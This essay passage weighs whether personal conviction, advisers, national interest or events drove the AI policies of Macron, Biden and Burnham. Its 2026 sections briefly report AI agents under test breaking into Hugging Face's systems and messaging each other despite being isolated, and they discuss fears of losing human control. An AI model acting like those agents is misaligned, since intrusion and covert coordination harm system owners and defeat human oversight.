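About 60 countries, including China and India, supported the AI Action Summit's final text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). They promised to narrow digital divides and avoid excessive concentration in the AI market. They praised the earlier summits' work on safety and "noted" the voluntary commitments companies had made there, without adding to them. The United States and Britain didn't sign. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address national security. The American vice president, JD Vance,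 had attacked excessive regulation in his speech.

France still did some work on safety. Ten days before the summit, it created INESIA, a national institute to coordinate the evaluation of AI systems, as a network of existing public bodies rather than a large new one. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *REPLAY* lists the three messages Macron drew from the summit, in his order: innovation and rapid acceleration, then trust, then international governance.

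Other European leaders had moved in the same direction. Ursula von der Leyen had quoted the statement on extinction risk in 2023. At the Paris summit in 2025, she said that past summits had laid the groundwork for safety and that this one was "focused on action" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). She added that some people expected models close to human reasoning within a year. She evidently still believed that AI was advancing fast, so Europe's fear of falling behind explains the new emphasis better than a change in her view of the technology.

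### An optimism older than Mistral

Macron's defenders can reply that Mistral's success can't have created his optimism, because he was enthusiastic about technology long before the company existed. In 2017 he said he wanted France to think and move like a start-up, and his first AI strategy came five years before Mistral was founded.

This answers the crudest version of the interest explanation, in which Macron began to like AI once France had an AI company to protect, but not a broader version that includes France's earlier interests. In 2018 France already had reactors and excellent mathematicians, whom Google and Facebook were hiring for laboratories in Paris. Any French president would have wanted those mathematicians to work for French companies. A researcher looking for Macron's beliefs from a time when France had no stake in AI would have to go back to before he was president, and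 probably before he held any public office.

His speeches also can't show whether conviction or national interest drives his AI policy. A sincere optimist in his position would almost certainly have given the Paris speech, and so would a president who privately thought AI was overrated but wanted the data centres.

Interest is also hard to treat as a rival to belief, because what counts as the national interest depends on how dangerous a leader thinks AI is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that strict rules would reduce France's growth by 10 units and an AI catastrophe would reduce it by 1,000. If the rules would prevent the catastrophe, they are worth having whenever its probability exceeds 1 per cent. A president who puts the probability at 0.1 per cent would reject the rules and one who puts it at 5 per cent would adopt them, though both would be serving the national interest. Macron's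 low estimate of the risk may have made protecting Mistral seem obviously in France's interest.

France's limited influence weakens that argument. Companies elsewhere build most frontier models, so European rules might prevent only a tenth of the danger. The probability would then have to exceed 10 per cent before the same rules were worth their cost. A French president could be quite worried about AI and still oppose strict European rules, while hoping for an international agreement that also bound the Americans and the Chinese.

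National interests can also conflict with one another. French film-makers and publishers wanted AI developers to disclose the works they used for training, and Mistral had reason to resist. Macron has spoken for both sides. At the Lumière Summit, a meeting on film and culture, he called for stronger copyright protection and for "taking back control" of AI and social media, according to Yeni Şafak's *Macron urges 'taking back control' from AI, social media*. He was talking about attention and creative work, not about AI systems escaping human control. When two French industries want different things, a leader's belief about which matters more may decide the policy.

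Only a decision in which Macron's convictions conflicted with the national interest could show which of them drove his policy. For instance, a president who was optimistic about AI might support light rules even when they helped American companies at Mistral's expense, while one who had come to fear AI might accept safety tests that delayed Mistral's products. Until 2026, Macron seems to have faced no public choice as clear as these.

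### New Delhi and Modi's development aims

Macron's priorities barely changed in the year after the Paris summit. In November 2025 he called for simpler European rules and home-grown AI models, as Science|Business reported. At the next AI summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that Europe was not "blindly focused on regulation" and was a "safe space" for innovation and investment, according to B360's *Macron tells AI summit he's determined to 'shape rules' with allies* (2026). Much of his speech concerned cooperation between France and India and opposition to technological domination by others. He also suggested that the summit's real name was "AI together", according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron*.

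Modi's framing of the summit around "impact", where France had used "action", suited India just as well. India has hundreds of millions of potential users of AI and a large software industry, but its companies don't lead in frontier models, so its government has reason to care more about access than about limits on the most advanced systems. In the official text, PM India's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), Modi said that AI "must be democratized" and become a means of inclusion, especially in the Global South. But he also insisted that people keep command in their own hands while giving AI an "open sky". He compared AI to satellite navigation, which suggests a route and leaves the decision to the driver. In this reassuring picture of control, the machine never resists. Modi also called for responsible frameworks to govern AI, and Kapoor (2026), in *India AI summit*, described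 him and Macron as striking a careful balance.

Two hosts from different countries and political traditions thus each described AI in the way that best suited their economies. If hosts' personal beliefs mattered most, it would be something of a coincidence for both descriptions to fit so well. It would be less of a coincidence if leaders who shared the summit's outlook were the most likely to volunteer to host.

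### Macron's warnings in the autumn of 2026

France held the presidency of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, in 2026. Political leaders and AI executives met during the G7 summit at Évian on 17 June, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Several serious incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, followed that summer. Macron was dealing with the companies before those incidents, although a host seeking investment would also have invited them.

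His language had changed by the autumn. Speaking beside Pope Leo XIV on 25 September, he said that leaders must not let the most powerful models end up in a few hands, or let rapid advances "lead us to lose control", as Noovo Info's *IA* (2026) reported in French. He asked for an international organisation on AI. He also warned of an unprecedented "anthropological" rupture affecting work, education and social ties, according to Libertatea's *Emmanuel Macron a cerut crearea unei organizații internaționale pentru reglementarea AI*. Such language is to be expected during a papal visit, so the speech alone would be weak evidence that his view had changed.

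The follow-up was more substantial. On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 politicians, executives and researchers in Paris, some by video, and secured a declaration known as the Paris Call. It differed greatly from the statement he had secured there 21 months earlier.

| | Summit statement, February 2025 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Safety of frontier models |
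| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Named among the risks to evaluate |
| AI companies | Not signatories | Nine or ten signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral |
| United States | Did not sign | Took part but did not sign |
| China | Signed | Did not sign |
| India | Signed as co-chair | Not among the listed signatories |

Sources differ on how many governments signed the declaration. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine, including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six, leaving out those three. All three took part in the meeting and the declaration stayed open to new signatories, so they may have signed late, or the Dutch list may include participants who hadn't signed.

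The developers promised to install mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They also agreed to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. The signatories set no common limit on acceptable risk. They were particularly careful about open-weight models, which made Mistral's name. They acknowledged the danger of people stripping out a model's safeguards, and in the same clause agreed to preserve the benefits of open-weight development.

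Macron went further in his own remarks that month. He said the fear of losing human control over AI was justified and proposed that models undergo audits and certification before release, roughly as toys do, according to Focus.ua's *ШІ потрібно перевіряти, як іграшки*. The comparison is less strict than it sounds, because EU law lets most toy makers check their own products against common standards. In an interview with Politico around the end of November, he called more clearly for independent tests before release, and for safety standards that Europe would discuss with the United States and China, as Kommersant's *Макрон* reported.

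France's interests had hardly changed. In the same interview, Macron said that Europe needed a frontier model of its own. He listed low-carbon electricity among France's advantages, according to Profile's *Отставание Евросоюза в развитии ИИ-технологий признал Макрон*, and called Europe's dependence on Nvidia's chips "very, very high", according to the Hindustan Times' *Emmanuel Macron says Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang poses no security threat*. He had made versions of all three points in February 2025. The simplest explanation based on national interest, that a leader's words follow the country's position, therefore can't account for his new warnings.

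A subtler version of the national-interest view can still explain Macron's position. An international organisation would give France a say over models that it doesn't build, and independent tests of the most capable systems would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies. Even Macron's speech to the Pope put the concentration of power ahead of loss of control. But France would have gained these advantages in 2025 too, when Macron was already calling for international governance without asking for tests before release. Something else must explain the timing, and the incidents of that summer are the obvious candidate. He alluded to them on 9 November, when he wrote that people had "already seen" the risks.

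Electoral interest is a weaker explanation, because Macron can't stand for a third consecutive term when he leaves office in May 2027. His appeal did win praise from Jean-Luc Mélenchon, a left-wing candidate to succeed him, and the Socialist leader, Olivier Faure, proposed a national authority to test AI systems before release. Warning about AI had become politically safe in France, so Macron's willingness to do it is weak evidence of how strongly he believes it.

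His continued promotion of French AI doesn't show that the warnings are insincere, since a worried president might well want a European company among those building the most powerful systems. But France has not yet made a sacrifice that would show he means them. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens by praising AI as a driver of progress, and its stated aim is to lay the foundations for "safe adoption". Mistral could sign it without changing its business. French support for a binding European law that made Mistral wait for independent approval before releasing a new frontier model would be much stronger evidence of conviction, because testing and delay would burden Mistral proportionately more than its larger American rivals. Macron has until May to propose such a law.

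## Biden and the view that advisers and officials supply the conviction

Aides to Joe Biden, US president from 2021 to 2025, described him as alarmed by AI and impatient to act, and in October 2023 he signed a long and detailed executive order on it. But officials had begun much of the work before he voiced any alarm in public, and they chose some of the evidence that alarmed him. According to the adviser explanation, Biden's concern may have been genuine, but it came from his staff, and he mainly added speed and the authority of his office.

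### The executive order and the work behind it

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, but it can use only the powers the president already has, and a later president can cancel it, as Trump did with Biden's AI order in January 2025.

The most demanding part of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers of large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their safety tests. The requirement at first covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. No known model had reached that level at the time. The order listed evading human control through deception as one of three examples of dangerous abilities, along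 with helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction and automating cyberattacks.

Much of the order extended earlier work. It cited the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. It also cited the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023. Both documents dealt with problems such as discrimination, privacy and unreliable systems.

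Some officials were already worried about more extreme dangers when they joined the administration. Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan came around early 2021 from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Almost all of CSET's money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded research on catastrophic risks from AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Matheny left in 2022 to run the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped to draft the order, including its reporting requirements. Critics saw these links as evidence of a donor's influence, but the links are also evidence that people around the president cared about extreme risks well before he spoke about them.

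The administration tried voluntary measures before it imposed rules. On 21 July 2023 it announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to run security tests before release, share more information about risks and improve protection against hackers, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). They also promised technical tools, such as watermarks, to show users when content was AI-generated, The Washington Times (2023) reported. Eight more companies joined in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as a "bridge to government action".

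The administration was already developing an executive order in July, the government technology news site MeriTalk reported on the day of the first commitments. Those voluntary commitments included two of the order's main elements, safety testing and labels for AI-generated content, three months before Biden signed it. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, led the work on both the commitments and the order, according to Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*.

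### How officials introduced Biden to AI

In March 2023 Arati Prabhakar, the director of the White House science office, took a laptop into the Oval Office to show Biden ChatGPT. A profile of her, Magzter's *The Behind the Scenes Technowizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, says the job of showing the president the benefits and dangers fell to her. Landers and Barr (2023), in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, date what seems to be the same demonstration to April. A White House official told them that Biden also saw an AI-generated image of himself, another of his dog, Commander, and deepfakes (fabricated videos) of himself.

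Biden's public language grew stronger over the following weeks. When a reporter asked on 4 April whether AI was dangerous, he said it remained to be seen but could be. In early May he told the heads of Google, Microsoft and other companies that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to Fox News. In *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy* on 1 June, Biden (2023) said he had met eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office and that some were very worried AI could "overtake human thinking and planning", but he did not say whether he agreed.

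The briefings came before the warnings, as the adviser explanation requires, but that doesn't show that they created Biden's concern. He might have asked for them because he was already uneasy. Barack Obama discussed recent advances in AI with him in 2022, and Biden urged Obama to work with the administration on policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months* (2023). Biden may therefore have taken an interest in AI before Prabhakar's demonstration, but in the accounts available, that interest also began with someone else telling him about it.

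Obama also advised Biden on AI. He met AI executives, researchers and campaigners, and discussed the subject with Biden over lunch in June 2023. An Obama aide told Landers and Barr that Obama had raised national security, bias and discrimination with the executives. The eventual order covered all three, although officials had already been working on most of them.

### The *Mission: Impossible* story

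The best-known claim about a leader's belief on AI is that a Tom Cruise film frightened Biden into regulating it. The story comes from *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report published the day he signed the order. According to the report, Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. The film's villain, a sentient AI called the Entity, sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Reed, who watched it with him, said that "if he hadn't already been concerned" about what could go wrong with AI, Biden "saw plenty more to worry about".

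Reed's conditional wording wryly implies that Biden was already worried and that the film added to his worry. His remark doesn't connect the film to the order. IT Brew (2023) gave a similar account the next day, reporting that Biden's concern had been building for months and that the film "only added" to it.

Other outlets presented the added worry as a cause. ComicBook.com's *Mission: Impossible - Dead Reckoning Made President Joe Biden Afraid of AI* (2023) said that the film had "inspired" Biden to issue the order. A day later, *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden’s new order* (Hagy and Jones, 2023) said that it "helped inspire" him, but noted that the order had been months in the making. The A.V. Club's headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*, said that his concern began with the film, the opposite of what Reed had said.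 The Blaze attributed the claim to Biden himself. A later newspaper column by Millard called the order perhaps the only one "ever inspired by Tom Cruise". Most of these articles quoted Reed's sentence in full, so readers could see that it didn't support what the articles claimed.

The dates make the stronger versions very unlikely. The film opened on 12 July 2023, nine days before the White House announced the first voluntary commitments and said an executive order was coming. Nobody has established when Biden saw it. Presidents can sometimes see films before the public, but he had warned company heads of "enormous danger" in May and had met the worried scientists by 1 June. The film could explain the order only if it accounted for a provision that officials hadn't already planned, and nobody has identified one.

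Boak and O'Brien named several other influences. Reed told them about the fake images and about voice cloning, which can turn three seconds of someone's speech into a fake conversation. A Nobel Prize-winning physicist told Biden how AI might help explain the origins of the universe, and another scientist showed him how it could model extreme weather. Biden also believed the government had acted too late on social media and young people were suffering as a result. This belief is the best candidate for a conviction of his own, because it was about a different technology and didn't depend on anyone demonstrating AI to him.

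Biden confirmed part of this account in the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023). He joked that he had watched a deepfake of himself and wondered, "When the hell did I say that?" He called three-second voice cloning "mind-blowing" and described how criminals could use it to trick families into sending money. He didn't mention the film or any AI escaping human control.

### The aides as witnesses

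Nearly all the detail about what alarmed Biden in private comes from Reed, who was well placed to know because he had been Biden's chief of staff during the vice presidency. He also had reasons to tell the story as he did. Biden was 80 and running for re-election, and many voters thought he was too old, so anecdotes about a curious president who kept asking questions helped the White House. Reed had also led the policy work, and an order that answered the president's personal concern would look more important than one that staff had produced.

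Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, and the unnamed officials who spoke to reporters had much the same interest as Reed. Their statements agree with his, but this adds little because they were all members of one staff launching a policy. Biden's remarks about deepfakes are better evidence, because parts of them sound unscripted. They show that voice cloning impressed him, but he could still have signed more or less the order his staff would have written anyway.

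Biden's description of the order suggests he was somewhat removed from its text. He told the audience that companies would have to "prove" their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them. The order required companies to report their test results, but not to get official approval before release. If speechwriters supplied the line, the speech is weak evidence of Biden's beliefs. If the line was his own, he either misunderstood a central provision or had wanted a stronger one, and his aides don't mention him asking for one in their accounts.

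### Whether Biden made the government move faster

Those who think Biden's own conviction drove the policy can point to his demand for speed. Zients said the president had told him, "We can't move at a normal government pace." Boak and O'Brien reported that Biden's science advisers and his Cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings. Four days before Biden signed the order, his meeting to review it ran for 70 minutes instead of the planned 30, despite a mass shooting in Maine and the war between Israel and Hamas.

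Biden signed the order quickly, about seven months after Prabhakar's demonstration, whereas NIST took two years to produce its risk framework after Congress asked for one. The comparison is too favorable to the order, though, because NIST consulted the public at length and delivered a finished framework, while the order mostly told agencies to start writing documents.

Biden's 2023 order gave NIST and other agencies 270 days for some tasks, which put the deadline in late July 2024. If he had signed it six months later, the same deadline would have fallen on 25 January 2025, five days after he left office. If his impatience saved those six months, it let agencies finish some of the work under a president who wanted it.

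But there are other explanations for the haste. ChatGPT had made AI urgent for most governments, and Congress was only beginning to debate safeguards. Biden signed the order two days before the Bletchley Park summit, which Kamala Harris was about to attend, and told his audience that she would show there how America was "setting the standard". The summit gave officials a deadline that Biden hadn't chosen. His instructions were also less consistent than Zients's quotation suggests. Landers and Barr quoted Zients as saying that Biden had told his team to move fast, but they also quoted a White House official as saying that Biden had told advisers to take the time they needed. A president can reasonably want both, but neither instruction is evidence that a particular decision would have gone differently without him.

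Particular provisions are easier to test than the general pace. Most had a clear predecessor:

| Provision | Earlier version | What aides reported about Biden's part |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department requires safety-test reports within 90 days | Companies' promises on testing, July 2023 | A general demand for speed |
| Commerce Department reports on labelling and watermarking methods within 240 days | Companies' promise on watermarking, July 2023 | He made it a priority |
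| NIST issues guidelines for safe development within 270 days | NIST's risk framework, January 2023 | Nothing specific |
| Agencies issue guidance against bias in housing and hiring | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, October 2022 | Nothing specific |

Watermarking is the policy that can most plausibly be attributed to Biden's own convictions. Boak and O'Brien wrote that he gave it priority because of the possibility of false images and sounds, and that he wanted to protect older Americans from callers who imitated their relatives. The companies promised watermarks in July, but he had seen the fake images in March or April, so his reaction could have influenced that promise too. But officials had chosen what to show him, and a demonstration about automated hiring might have left him with a different priority.

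The deadlines don't match his reported priorities. Rules on safety testing were due in 90 days, but the department had 240 days to report on methods of labelling AI content and could issue its guidance later. Technical standards take longer to develop than a demand for information, so the difference is only weak evidence that someone else set the timetable. The official who briefed reporters said safety and security tasks had the earliest deadlines, but didn't attribute that choice to Biden.

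Political interest can explain much of the rest. Trade unions and civil rights groups, both important supporters of Biden's party, pressed the White House to deal with present harms. Another Democratic president would have faced the same pressure. The large AI companies had already accepted voluntary versions of several measures, so Biden risked little by signing.

The adviser explanation also has a weakness, because presidents choose their advisers. Biden had known Reed for years and assigned him the subject. If he chose people whose judgement he shared, their work partly reflected his views, even where he contributed no ideas. Notes of the 70-minute meeting could distinguish between the two explanations if they showed him overruling his staff. Under American law, the public can begin requesting his presidential records in January 2030, but Biden can keep confidential advice closed until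 2037.

### AI talks with Xi Jinping

Diplomacy with China should reveal more about a president's own beliefs, because the two countries' leaders settle the main points in person. Biden and Xi reached two understandings on AI, and their officials held one round of talks in between.

The first came at a country estate south of San Francisco on 15 November 2023. According to the official American summary, the two leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks. It is unclear which side proposed this. Under an executive order Biden had signed 16 days earlier, it was already American policy to promote AI safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". In October, Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison had urged the two presidents to discuss AI when they met. Biden told reporters afterwards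 that almost every leader he met wanted to talk about AI, which explains why the subject came up but not what he believed about it.

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had agreed in January to hold them that spring. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's technology industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. A president with a strong conviction about AI risk might have pressed for a second round, though China would also have had to agree.

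On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". American officials had developed this policy and asked China to adopt it well before then. In October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the Pentagon's review of nuclear policy committed the United States to keeping a human involved in such decisions. Britain and France made similar commitments that year, and in May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to follow.

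Biden had nothing to gain from voters by then, since he had withdrawn from the presidential race in July and his party had lost the election less than two weeks earlier. This is slight evidence that he acted from conviction. But he also gave up nothing by agreeing to the understanding, because it restated American policy and included no means of checking compliance. The belief behind it may not have been mainly about AI. Biden had worked on nuclear arms control since the 1970s, so a long-standing fear of nuclear war would explain his interest at least as well as a newer fear of AI.

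Biden's position as president mattered more clearly than his beliefs did. Dean could ask China for a commitment on nuclear weapons, but the answer had to come from Xi, who gave it in a meeting with the American president. Any president willing to hold that meeting and follow the officials' brief could have received the same answer.

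## Burnham, Carney and the view that events move leaders

In November 2026 the leaders of France, Canada and Britain all called for international controls on AI within three weeks. Emmanuel Macron secured the Paris Call on the 9th, Mark Carney spoke in Shenzhen on the 18th, and Andy Burnham gave evidence to British lawmakers on the 30th. According to the view that events move leaders, they acted so close together because AI systems had become much more capable and had begun to cause serious incidents, and almost anyone else in their jobs would have done much the same.

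### Starmer's growth-first policy

Keir Starmer's Labour government, which preceded Burnham's and lasted from July 2024 to July 2026, treated AI mainly as a source of economic growth. Labour's election manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. By December 2025 the government still hadn't introduced a bill, as a Labour supporter of such rules complained in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025).

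In January 2025 Starmer adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to build data centres and spread AI through public services and the economy. Matt Clifford, who had organised Sunak's summit, wrote it. Clifford worked on a safety agenda under one prime minister and a growth agenda under the next, which makes it less likely that advisers alone set the direction of British policy.

A month later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). He also renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the announcement from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy. But the government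 changed its public case for the institute more than the institute itself. Kyle promised that its work would not change, and its researchers went on studying how AI might undermine human control.

Starmer's ministers had some of the evidence that later alarmed Burnham. In December 2025 AISI reported that AI models could complete around half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from under 9 per cent in 2023. The length of some cyber tasks that models could finish unaided was doubling about every eight months, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

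The next month the House of Lords debated superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, began with AI's "transformative potential" for science, public services and growth (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). In March the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that many experts took seriously the possibility of losing control of advanced AI. He didn't say whether the government shared their concern.

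Evidence of danger is therefore not enough to alarm a government. A more plausible version of the events explanation is that politicians pay little attention to test results until the danger appears outside the laboratory.

### The incidents of 2026

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model showed that AI could find software flaws on a scale that worried banks and governments. The blogger oliritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the case for regulation had relied on hypothetical abilities in 2024, but became real when Mythos uncovered thousands of unknown vulnerabilities. On 15 April two of Starmer's ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), told business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that new models were becoming able to do work that had previously needed a small number of highly skilled criminals. Their letter was about cyber defence, and the government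 still didn't introduce a bill on frontier AI.

In July, the month Burnham took office, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack and that the agents had exchanged messages although they were supposed to be isolated. On 4 September the House of Commons science committee asked Narayan, in a letter published by UK Parliament, whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

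Warnings from inside the industry followed. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing the companies racing to build self-improving AI of gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger said there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

In the last week of November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and state pensions, to take some services offline. Burnham told lawmakers that its speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Investigators had found no evidence that personal data had been stolen, and payments continued. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* noted that nobody had established who was responsible.

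This sequence fits the view that events move leaders quite well. Politicians had known since at least 2023 that such incidents were possible, but by the end of 2026 a British prime minister had to answer for one in his own government's computers.

### What Burnham told the Liaison Committee

The chairs of the House of Commons' specialist committees question the prime minister together as the Liaison Committee. One of them, Liam Byrne, published a transcript of the exchange on AI in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He had asked about companies that were starting to use AI to improve AI without people involved, and about the risk of losing control.

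Burnham replied by reading from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which he had received the day before from AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed that, without a change of course, AI's abilities might outgrow people's capacity to supervise and control them. They said they were highly uncertain about this and about whether AI could ever build more capable AI with no human involvement.

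The directors drew much of their evidence from the companies, according to the Russian edition of the business magazine Inc. Anthropic reported that in August its Claude models did most of the work in 26 per cent of its research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Neither figure amounts to full recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic had recorded no fully autonomous development of a new model.

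The letter's argument holds even without full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will need other AI systems to do some of the checking. Any mistakes those systems miss could then affect the next generation of models. The directors acknowledged that progress might slow for reasons including shortages of computing power and training data, and the difficulty AI systems have in interpreting ambiguous results. They wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, The Straits Times reported.

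Burnham's own comment was less cautious than the passages he read out. He told the committee that the prospect of recursive self-improvement appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, this is Burnham's comment on the letter, though The Straits Times attributed the words to AISI.

He also used "tipping point" to mean two different things. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he told the committee the world was already at the point where AI "could tip into a technology that creates significant harm". The official statement released that day, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), used the term for a future moment when AI could improve itself without human direction. A person could accept that AI already makes cyberattacks worse but doubt that self-improving AI is close.

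To support his warning, Burnham said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Reports can increase because there are more attacks or because victims and investigators get better at recognising the use of AI. Burnham gave no breakdown, so the statistic can't show how much of the increase came from more attacks.

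He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and proposed four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks, perhaps from inside the companies.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that developers keep it away from bad actors.

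Burnham wants these to form the basis of a "Manchester Compact", which the G20 would agree at its summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. He acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long to act. AISI was due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 met in Miami, and Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries. He insisted he did not want to alarm anyone, and spoke about AI's benefits for health research and productivity.

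### Did Burnham lead or follow?

Burnham had spent about nine years as mayor of Greater Manchester, where his best-known causes were buses, housing and homelessness. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026), written in his first week as prime minister, described a programme of regional investment and decentralisation and urged him not to neglect AI diplomacy. It quoted Narayan's warning about AI and Burnham's promises of domestic reform, but nothing from Burnham on AI.

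Burnham's own account suggests that he didn't bring a strong conviction about AI into office. He gave Narayan a seat in the Cabinet in July, but told the Liaison Committee that he "had to be persuaded" to do so and "wasn't necessarily convinced of the need for that". Politicians like to claim foresight, so this admission is fairly good evidence. It also gives some support to the adviser explanation, because somebody persuaded him months before the attack on the pensions department. He credited Narayan with raising everyone's understanding of AI since then.

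By September Burnham had accepted that AI posed risks, but he didn't sound alarmed. On 9 September Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked him about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security, and added that it could also help keep the country safer. On the same day Darren Jones, a former Labour minister, wrote to him calling for an international treaty on superintelligence. Jones asked him to put the subject on the agenda of the G7 and G20, according to Gaydio. Burnham later said that he had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. It is unclear whether Jones's letter influenced that promise.

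Narayan used stronger language than the prime minister on 12 October. In a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he said that people were crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and had to build machines that left humans in charge. He had also been AI minister under Starmer, so a change of minister can't explain the change of tone. He referred to the "extraordinary predictions" that companies and their employees had made in recent weeks, which suggests that events had affected him. The new prime minister could also have let him speak more freely.

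Byrne's committee published its report, *Guardrails for Growth*, about two weeks before Burnham's appearance, and Byrne said at the hearing that the prime minister's principles echoed it. Burnham's proposals address many of the same issues, but the committee wanted laws, as Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains.

| Subject | Committee's report | Burnham on 30 November |
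|---|---|---|
| Human control | A new regulator can pause high-risk training and suspend services | People can detect problems and step in |
| Incidents | The law makes developers report incidents and near misses | Developers should report incidents quickly |
| Independent checks | The law gives the regulator power to require them | AISI offers to evaluate companies' models |
| International action | Ministers publish G20 objectives within three months and assess options for a treaty | G20 leaders agree the Manchester Compact |

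Burnham therefore followed others on the danger and on most of the principles. Macron's Paris Call had already listed loss of control among the risks that companies should evaluate. Burnham's own contribution was the authority of his office, since only a prime minister could set up and chair a Cabinet committee on AI or commit Britain's G20 presidency to the subject.

Burnham made the decision about the G20 two months before the AISI letter, so the letter can't have caused it. It probably didn't cause his November warning either. He told Byrne he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. He had also questioned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date. He said some people in the AI companies had become worried about the pace of progress and thought governments needed to intervene. The letter more likely gave him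 authoritative wording for a warning he already intended to give.

So far Burnham has given up little because of his concern. His statement on 30 November promised stricter cyber security rules for essential services, but not a law on frontier AI. The government's Budget had set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The sum is substantial, but voters who fear cyberattacks would probably approve of it. Adopting the committee's proposal for a regulator with power to stop training would be better evidence that Burnham had become convinced, because he would risk losing investment and the companies' cooperation.

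Britain also has an economic interest in the third guardrail. More than 12,500 people work in the British industry that checks AI systems, according to Cavanaugh and Singer, and Byrne's committee thought such services could become a major export. International rules requiring independent checks would create customers for these services. But this interest existed before the autumn, so it explains the proposal's content better than its timing.

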